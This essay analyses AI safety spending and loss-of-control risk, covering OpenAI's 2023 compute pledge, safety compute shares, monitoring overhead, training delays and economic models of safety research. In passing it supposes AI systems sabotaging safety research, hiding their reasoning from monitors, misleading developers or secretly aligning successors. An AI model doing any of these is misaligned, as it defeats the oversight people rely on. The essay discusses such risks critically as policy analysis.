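Companies also have strong reasons to choose a small number. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026. The day before the sale, a public statement that now has more than 1,000 signatories had drawn attention to the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. A company in that position might prefer to publish no figure, and if the law required one,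 its lawyers would probably want it as low as its experts could defend.

The objection also applies to words, because "low" reassures people without data behind it and nobody can show that it is wrong. Anthropic presumably wouldn't call a 30% risk low, so the word already has an upper limit, which the company could publish. Regulators could reasonably require companies to publish this limit, along with figures that regulators can check against company records. These might include how many test runs could reach the internet, how many of those went beyond their limits, and what share of planted misbehaviour the monitors caught.

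A legal limit on the overall probability would be much harder to enforce, because a developer could meet it by changing its assumptions. The bowtie model's estimate, for example, rises from 12.4% to 37.7% if its barriers' failures overlap as much as possible. Under a 20% limit, the developer would pass or fail depending on an assumption that nobody can yet test.

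## What has been promised and spent on the control problem

A company's spending on safety should be easier to check than its estimate of the risk, because companies keep records of the chips they run and the people they pay. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on their safety spending since 2023. Most are percentages of such different totals that 20% in one announcement can represent less work than 6% in another.

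### The pledge of July 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on keeping control of superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the team, says, "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". OpenAI's existing methods relied on people supervising models, and it expected these methods to stop working once models were much more capable than their supervisors.

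Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. The company added in a footnote that a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, then use vast amounts of compute to multiply its work. To align the first such system, the team would need to do three things.

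1. Develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to judge. AI systems would help with the judging, and the team would study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. Check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the checks catch the worst of them.

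This plan explains why OpenAI promised compute. A laboratory can hire only a limited number of good researchers, but it can run as many automated ones as its chips allow. The nine Anthropic agents that later worked on weak-to-strong training were a small-scale use of the same idea.

A misaligned automated researcher could produce work that is subtly wrong, or wrong on purpose, so people have to be able to trust the first one before they use it on stronger systems. The second and third steps are meant to establish that trust, but both become less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested.

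### Twenty per cent of what

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", which excludes any compute it secured later. If the company set aside that amount and kept buying chips, the reserved part would quickly become a small share of its total compute. The table assumes that capacity triples every year.

| Time since the pledge | Total capacity | Reserved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
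| At the start | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| One year | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| Two years | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Three years | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |
| Four years | 8,100 | 20 | 0.2% |

Tripling is a realistic assumption. According to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, three times as much as the year before. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on compute also triples each year. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more calculations with the same power, so the amount of computation has probably grown even faster.

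OpenAI also said that it would dedicate the compute "over the next four years", but did not say how much it would dedicate each year. A person familiar with the team told Fortune that nobody explained whether this meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. The schedule matters a great deal. Suppose that the 2023 stock of compute can do 100 units of work a year, and that OpenAI triples its capacity at the start of each following year. Its capacity over the four years is then 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units.

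| What the pledge might mean | Units over four years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has, every year | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 | 0.5% |

The most generous reading gives 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "to date" rule out the first row, but many readers took the pledge that way. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, told its newsletter subscribers that the team had "20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which suggests that the promise included future purchases.

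### What the team received

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the ten-month-old team and moving them to other work.

Jeremy Kahn's Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), drew on about half a dozen sources who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for more compute between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.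 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, Sutskever stopped coming to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case the board dispute can't explain the shortage.

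These people all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, though he gave no percentage. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The team published its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

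Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in public. They thanked him and agreed that the company had to keep raising the standard of its safety work, but they defended a different approach, with more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. They didn't say whether the team had received its compute.

A few months later, OpenAI responded to a group of US senators who had asked whether it would honour the pledge. It said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety over several years. It added that the commitment had always applied to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team", and that the company was still upholding it.

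The original announcement partly supports this answer. In the main text, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team was never entitled to all of it. But the summary at the top mentioned the new team and the 20% in one sentence, and anyone who read only that would reasonably have assumed the compute was for the team.

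The answer's reference to "AI safety" is harder to defend. In 2023, OpenAI said the pledged work would be in addition to its efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse. If the pledge covers every kind of safety work, OpenAI could count filters that it needs to sell its products and would presumably have built anyway.

In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that the team received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that figure counts chips rather than the work they do, the team's share of the work would be smaller. For example, if the old chips run at a third of the average speed, 2% of the chips do only about 0.7% of the work.

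Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

Whether 1% to 2% broke the promise depends on how the promise is read. If capacity was tripling annually, it grew about two and a half times during the team's ten months. Reserving 20% of the 2023 stock would then have meant 20% of total capacity at the start and 8% at the end, several times what the team reportedly received. Reserving 5% would have meant a share falling from 5% to 2%, so even on this reading the team would have received less than promised for almost its whole existence. Fortune's sources and The New Yorker's figure concern only this team, and other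 teams may have used some of the promised compute.

OpenAI can still keep the promise only under the last reading, in which most of the compute arrives at the end. The four years run until July 2027. On the assumptions in the second table, OpenAI could deliver all 20 units in the final year with about 0.7% of that year's capacity. It could therefore keep the promise to the letter even though it has disbanded the team it announced in the same sentence.

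### Safety shares in 2026

Anthropic has published a share of a more clearly defined total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Research and development done by AI took about 12%. Anthropic gave both estimates in a September analysis of how to measure the pace of AI development. The company suggested that tracking compute could help, and mentioned reserving some for safety and limiting the amount available to AI research agents.

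The 6% is safety's share of the compute Anthropic uses for research and development, which excludes compute used to answer customers' questions. Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute would be 3% if research and development use half of the total, or 1.5% if they use a quarter.

A single week may also be unrepresentative. A company that trains a large model one month and tests it the next could report very different safety shares for the two months without any change in its annual spending. This week ended just before Anthropic began searching its records for break-ins, so the figure doesn't include whatever it spent on safety in response. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety.

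Still, even a small share can now be a large sum. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If half of that went to research and development, 6% of that half would be $1.2 billion a year, almost three times the $433 million that Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in 2023. An organisation whose budget grows this fast can cut safety's share every year and still greatly increase the amount it spends on safety. Either figure can mislead on its own, because the total affects how many experiments researchers can run, while the share shows whether safety work is keeping pace with the development of more capable models.

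Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims more vaguely in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. These efforts include policy work and senior staff's time, neither of which needs many chips. The claim could therefore be true even with 6% of research compute going to safety, but nobody could test it without knowing what counts as effort.

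OpenAI's main figure for 2026 is also 20%, but it is unrelated to the pledge. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI introduced after the attack on Hugging Face to monitor its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, and OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

Monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the work it covers, so its share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much work the system covers. If it covers a tenth, OpenAI uses another 2 units of compute for every 100 units of ordinary work, which is just under 2% of the new total. If it covers everything, OpenAI uses another 20 units, or about 17% of the new total. A news report could accurately give the overhead as 20% in either case.

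### Delays and limits announced in November

On 30 November 2026, both companies announced measures other than budgets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the speed of AI development. He also describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

The main promise is Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

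Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports how the company is using the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from teams that train and run its models to security, alignment and monitoring. It was moving well over 100, though it is unclear whether that number includes those already moved. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted environments that make its models harder to steal. Much of this work protects Anthropic against outside attackers. It is worthwhile, and it also makes the systems harder for an AI agent to break out of, but it isn't research on how to align a superintelligence.

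Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances its capabilities, it won't use that model to make future models more capable, though it can use it for safety work immediately. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides which work is exempt from the 14-day rule. The post points out that the delay wasn't entirely new, since Anthropic had told investors in October, before it went public, that it was postponing a training run by more than a month to protect its models from theft.

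The October document weakens the claim that the delay was a new sacrifice, but it also makes the delay more credible. Companies can face legal action for making false statements to investors, so the blogger believes Anthropic did delay something. Better evidence may soon come from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could compare the planned and actual dates, and publish the result if their terms allow it.

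METR recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, progress that once took 12 months takes six. Adding the full six-week delay makes it about seven and a half months, still much faster than before. The delay's real effect on progress is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects in the meantime.

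OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they think even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control. They want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

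OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other tests, for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on this measure despite the commercial sensitivity. It thinks the criteria for moving past the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which has become harder as the models have become more capable.

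The 2023 pledge of compute set how much the company would spend, regardless of what the research achieved, whereas this threshold sets what it has to demonstrate, however much it must spend to do so. A threshold is closer to what the public needs, provided that someone other than the developer decides whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI also said that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that pausing its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost".

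### Money for outside researchers

Companies and governments also pay for research outside the laboratories. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a global fund for independent alignment research that the UK's AI Security Institute created. OpenAI says the grant helps make the fund one of the largest of its kind so far.

At its rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends as much as this $7.5 million grant on compute and infrastructure in less than two hours. The comparison is a little unfair because the grant funds a different kind of work. OpenAI argues that leading companies are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of compute, while independent researchers can pursue other approaches, including conceptual ones. A mathematician working on a proof mostly needs a salary, and the grant could pay 50 mathematicians $150,000 each for a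 year.

Outside researchers who want to study the most capable systems need access as well as money. Wijk and colleagues could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let them read its agents' messages, which no grant would have bought them. When a company funds researchers directly, it can also decide whether to renew their grants. A fund run by a public institute reduces this problem because the institute, rather than the donor, manages the grants.

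### Why the figures cannot be added together

The table shows what each figure measures, for readers who want to combine them into one number for how much the industry spends on keeping control of AI.

| Figure | Measured against | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023: 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, over four years |
| The New Yorker's report on 2023–24: 1% to 2% | OpenAI's computing power | One team |
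| Anthropic, July 2026: 6% | Research and development compute in one week | Whatever Anthropic classes as safety work |
| OpenAI, August 2026: 20% | Compute cost of the monitored work | Monitoring |
| Anthropic, November 2026: six weeks | Its earlier training schedule | Delay to one model |
| Anthropic, November 2026: well over 100 people | Nothing (a headcount) | Security, alignment and monitoring |
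| OpenAI's grant: $7.5 million | Nothing (a sum of money) | Independent alignment research |

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses half to serve customers and half for research and development. It uses 6% of its research and development compute, or 3 units, on safety. Monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed for 10 units of risky training, which is another 2 units. Filters that block harmful requests use 4% of the compute that serves customers, or 2 more units. Safety therefore takes 7 of the 100 units, or 7%. Adding the three percentages would wrongly give 30%, because each is a share of a different amount.

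Even 7% may be too high. If the company counts monitoring as safety work, the 3 units already include the 2 units of monitoring, and the total is only 5%. Research on controlling future systems would then use just 1 unit in 100.

Even after everything is converted to the same units, the total would mix work with different purposes. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison protects the public from a user, but not from a model that misleads its own developers. Monitoring may catch such a model today but miss a more capable one that has learned to hide its reasoning. Control research is meant to find methods that will work on the more capable model, and it may produce nothing useful for years. A company could halve this research and still report double the total by monitoring more of its work.

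Some work also belongs in more than one category. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it a better product and may also make it easier to control. One company might count the whole training run as safety work, and another might count none of it. Pauses are even harder to classify. If a company leaves a fifth of its chips idle for a month because it doesn't trust its safeguards, it gives up a lot for safety but does no research with those chips.

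## What more safety research would buy, and the limits of one developer's effort

The companies that announced safety budgets didn't say how much they expected the money to lower the risk. Economists model the risk as falling when spending rises. They have to assume how fast it falls before they can work out how much is worth spending and who should pay for it.

### The price of a lower risk

American agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* At $10 million per death, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual American output per person of about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans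 to give up nearly 4% of GDP. He sees little reason to think 4% was the best amount.

In his model, a person divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a ten-year period. Each dollar she spends on safety costs her some enjoyment now and makes it slightly more likely that she has a future. She should keep spending until the next dollar would cost her more than it is worth. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, the best s satisfies

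s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what her remaining life is worth in years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. For a quick estimate, Jones uses an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Multiplying these by 180 gives the share of her income she should spend, about 1.8%.

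His full model allows for diminishing returns. The risk that remains after spending x is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending could remove half of it, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. By the same formula, this enormous sum would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.67%.

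Jones also drew the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged more than 8% of GDP, and in most cases it was at least 1%, or roughly $290 billion a year for the United States. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His main results give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes.

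The first two results below are Jones's own, and the others come from putting new values into his formula.

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 10% | about 40% |
| Risk is 0.12% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | about 7% |
| A year's GDP removes 15% of the removable risk | 0% |

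The 10% is the median from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, and the 0.12% is the sceptics' final estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's paired project. Both estimates cover longer periods than Jones's ten years, so these rows are only illustrations. Still, someone who puts the risk at either 1% or 10% should want to spend far more than anyone does now, while someone who puts it below about 0.24% should spend nothing.

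The last two rows are more troubling, because nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of spending removes. In a January 2025 draft of the paper, Jones changed one input at a time, and the best level of spending stayed above 5% of GDP in every case he showed. But it falls to zero if the values are only slightly more pessimistic. He acknowledges that spending may not be worthwhile if the risk is low and the available methods don't work well.

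### Three uses for the same chips

In Jones's model, safety spending comes out of consumption, but an AI developer has to take compute for safety research from its other work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (October 2026, revised November), the economist Li Gan asks which work that compute should come from. His hypothetical developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Safety research therefore gets about 9% of the developer's research compute, which is already generous by recent standards. Anthropic reported 6% for one week in July.

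The model covers the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months. During that time the developer may permanently lose control, and the monthly hazard rate is

(state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

State risk comes from operating a model of a given capability, so it builds up for as long as the developer stays at that level. Step risk comes from training a more capable model, and slowing down doesn't change its total. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves all later hazard, because e^(−0.69) is about 0.5.

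With 5% of compute, safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, which halves the hazard about every eight months. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns some things by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety research. Quadrupling that share to 20% therefore speeds up learning by only 50%, and the hazard then halves about every five and a half months.

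A regulator in the model can reduce the value of services customers receive over the 18 months by up to 11.5%, and can delay any capability by up to a year. If she keeps safety research at a constant share of compute, these limits allow a share of 14.8%, which lowers the probability of losing control from 75% to 58%. If she instead starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the time the developer is halfway to the final capability level, the probability falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all the hazard that follows, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early because the developer's total is still small.

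### Why the answer depends on the starting point

The same policy lowers a starting probability of 25% to 14%. In percentage points, it seems less than half as useful as before. The two results look much more alike when measured as cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period and equals −ln(1 − P), where P is the probability of catastrophe.

| Probability at full speed | Cumulative hazard | Probability with more safety research | Cumulative hazard | Hazard remaining |
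|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 51.0% | 0.714 | 51% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 13.8% | 0.148 | 51% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 5.3% | 0.054 | 51% |
| 5% | 0.051 | 2.6% | 0.026 | 52% |

The policy roughly halves the hazard in every row, so the final probability depends almost entirely on Gan's starting probability. The halving is also largely an assumption. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also guessed that careful regulation would reduce it to 40%. He treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match. For the 25% case, he assumed the pause would cut the hazard by the same proportion.

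He describes the results as "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, rather than estimated catastrophe probabilities". The AI Futures Project was also only giving an example and said it was highly uncertain. The model assumes that the danger ends when the developer reaches the final level. In one test where the danger continued, a fixed rule with the same 11.5% budget left a 99% probability of catastrophe.

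The model is more useful for comparing policies, and it shows strongly diminishing returns to safety research. A budget of 11.5% of customer services lowers the probability of losing control from 75% to 51%. Tripling that budget lowers it to 34%, and doubling it again lowers it to 21%. The initial budget reduces cumulative hazard by 0.67, tripling it by a further 0.30, and the final doubling, which adds the most spending, by only 0.18.

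### Who should give up compute

At the allocation Gan examines, taking compute from capability research cuts the hazard by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because it delays dangerous abilities and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But slowing capability research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when the research is finished.

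If customers could eventually use more than about 63.5% of all compute, that wait loses a lot of value, and the compute for extra safety research should come from cutting some of their services now. If they couldn't use that much, some of it should come from capability research too.

This result depends on how the developer already divides its compute. Gan finds that capability research should give up some compute regardless if it already uses more than 64% of the total, since trimming a large programme causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from research. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

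### Proposed minimum shares

Gan reports that Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share is more than five times the 6% that Anthropic reported, although "ethical use" could include work unrelated to keeping control of AI.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, which lets them keep earning revenue, and eventually at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research and called it safety research. It would rise once auditors were satisfied with the results.

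A forum post by ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, calls for commitments to devote 25% of compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. The 25% comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of construction costs. The 205-point threshold comes from a comparison with Chernobyl. By ptd's figures, Chernobyl cost $700 billion and the worst AI-related attack so far cost about $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when the strongest public model scored 169. If danger doubles every five points, AI would match Chernobyl after a little over seven doublings, at close to 205 points.

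As ptd admits, this is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is especially weak because a plant's safety budget buys equipment that engineers already know how to build, such as containment walls and backup pumps, while much of an AI developer's safety budget goes to searching for methods that may not exist. The proposal's main merit is that it sets a condition in advance, and ptd presents it as a modest first commitment that could prepare for stronger ones.

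Gan's equations suggest, roughly, that the probability would fall from 75% to about 46% if safety research got a constant 25% of compute and customers gave up the extra 20 points. That is slightly better than the 51% from the front-loaded policy, but it would take more than twice as much compute from customers.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest waiting until automated research passes a danger threshold, then giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safer uses. They aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm.

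Any minimum share also requires someone to check how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report their compute by purpose and outside auditors to verify the reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could log every job. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error would be tolerable under a 20% limit but would exceed the 5% that the AI Futures Project would allow.

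### Safety work that also advances capability

Auditors would have trouble classifying much of the work even with perfect logs. A better way to supervise a model on difficult tasks might make it both safer and better at those tasks. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and thinks companies will always understand their own projects better than a regulator does.

Its solution is to require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that did capability research under this rule would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. But companies may keep their best production code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to the models they use.

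The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capability as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research. That would double the effective capability budget, which is officially only 5%. If progress grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's baseline, cutting capability research from 50% to 5% of compute slows progress to 32% of its former pace, or to 45% if the side effects of safety research are included.

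Gan also considered a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Using minimax regret, he found that uncertainty about its productivity adds very little risk, because nearly the same shares are best whether productivity is high or low. Not knowing whether safety research also advances capability adds up to 5.9 percentage points of risk at the 11.5% budget when customers can use all the compute that research frees. Such side effects shorten the delays, so a regulator who knew about them could have chosen more safety research.

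### What compute can't buy

A clear rule about when to stop and a person with the authority to apply it might have helped OpenAI's staff act on the June alert about the test behind the Hugging Face attack, but more chips wouldn't have. The AI Futures Project lists arrangements of this kind, such as naming someone who can withdraw a model that behaves badly.

Some research also depends more on time than on compute. A mathematician may need months to find a proof, and investigators can't study how a model behaves over a year of use until the year has passed. In Gan's baseline, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and quadrupling the safety share speeds up learning by half. If three-quarters needs no dedicated compute, the speedup falls to a quarter. Slowing capability research then becomes relatively more useful, because it gives every kind of learning more time.

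### Research done by AI systems

Compute can replace researchers to the extent that AI systems can do the research, as OpenAI hoped when it made its Superalignment pledge. The best evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's nine agents far outperformed people at weak-to-strong training, but they could score their attempts against the correct answers. This suggests that AI can make rapid, cheap progress on safety problems where a computer can mark the results, which is not yet possible for the problem of keeping control of a superintelligence.

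Gan's paper is a small example of research done partly by AI. Under his direction, Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft. Gan then checked the output.

The time researchers need to check AI systems' work limits how much those systems can speed up safety research. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, and she can check an AI system's version in one. She can then complete ten times as many projects, but a thousand times more compute won't raise that number unless checking gets faster. She could have another AI system do the checking, but then she has to know whether she can trust that system.

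It is also hard to decide when to do the research. More capable models should be better at alignment research, which is a reason to save some effort for later. In Gan's model, this improvement could outweigh the advantages of starting early only if safety research became more than about three times as productive by the end of the period. But more capable models are also better able to sabotage the research.

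The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would delay when a model could secretly align its successor to itself. The project would ideally exempt safety research from this rule. The newest and least understood models could then work on the methods meant to control them, so the exemption would need especially careful checking.

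### One developer among several

Gan's model has only one developer and represents rivals through the 12-month limit on delay. In reality, several companies are building advanced systems, and a loss of control at any of them could affect everyone.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of their AI over some period. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the chance is still 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If all five halve their risks to 1%, it falls to 4.9%. A modest safety improvement can therefore reduce the overall risk more if every developer adopts it than a perfect one used by a single developer.

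The joint risk, meaning the chance that at least one company loses control, also grows over time. The AI Futures Project's example allows three companies an average risk of 1% a month each. After 17 months, the joint risk is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%.

It also matters which developer improves. If one careless company has a 6% risk and four careful ones have 1% each, the joint risk is 9.7%. Eliminating the risk at one careful company lowers it to 8.8%, while eliminating it at the careless one lowers it to 3.9%. The companies most willing to spend on safety are probably not the ones where the spending would help most.

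These figures are based on the assumption that each developer's risk is independent, but developers use similar training methods, publish in the same places and hire each other's staff. Part of each developer's 2% risk may come from a flaw they all share.

| Source of each developer's 2% | All five at 2% | One developer reaches zero | Everyone fixes the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 9.6% | 7.8% | no shared flaw |
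| 1.5% from a shared flaw, about 0.5% from separate causes | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| A shared flaw only | 2% | 2% | 0% |

When one developer's failure is enough to cause a disaster, the overall risk is lower if developers' failures are correlated than if they are independent, although correlation makes a set of safeguards less reliable. If the failures come from a shared flaw, a company that fixes it only in its own models barely reduces the overall risk, because other developers' models still have the flaw. Publishing the fix could remove most or all of the risk.

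Rivalry can cancel the benefit of one company's caution. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that whenever one company holds back, its rivals can release better models and win its customers, investors and researchers. It adds that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the example of five developers, suppose one slows down and eliminates its risk, but the other four rush to take its customers and their risks each rise from 2% to 2.5%. The joint risk is still 9.6%.

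More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies similarly said in a July 2026 statement that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, as reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The AI Futures Project is somewhat more hopeful about countries. It argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

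A careful company may also make its rivals more careful. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices mainly to get the job. Spreading a practice this way also does little good if Anthropic's own standard is too low, as thezvi believes it is.

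Companies could instead agree to slow down together. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists three obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that a court could treat such a deal as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions, including one for cooperative research, give only partial protection.

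Six companies promised in September's White House Accord to meet regularly and set safety standards. According to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the accord may give them some legal protection, but a lawsuit already accuses four of them of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. A developer can publish a safety method without an agreement like this, but can't make its rivals use it.
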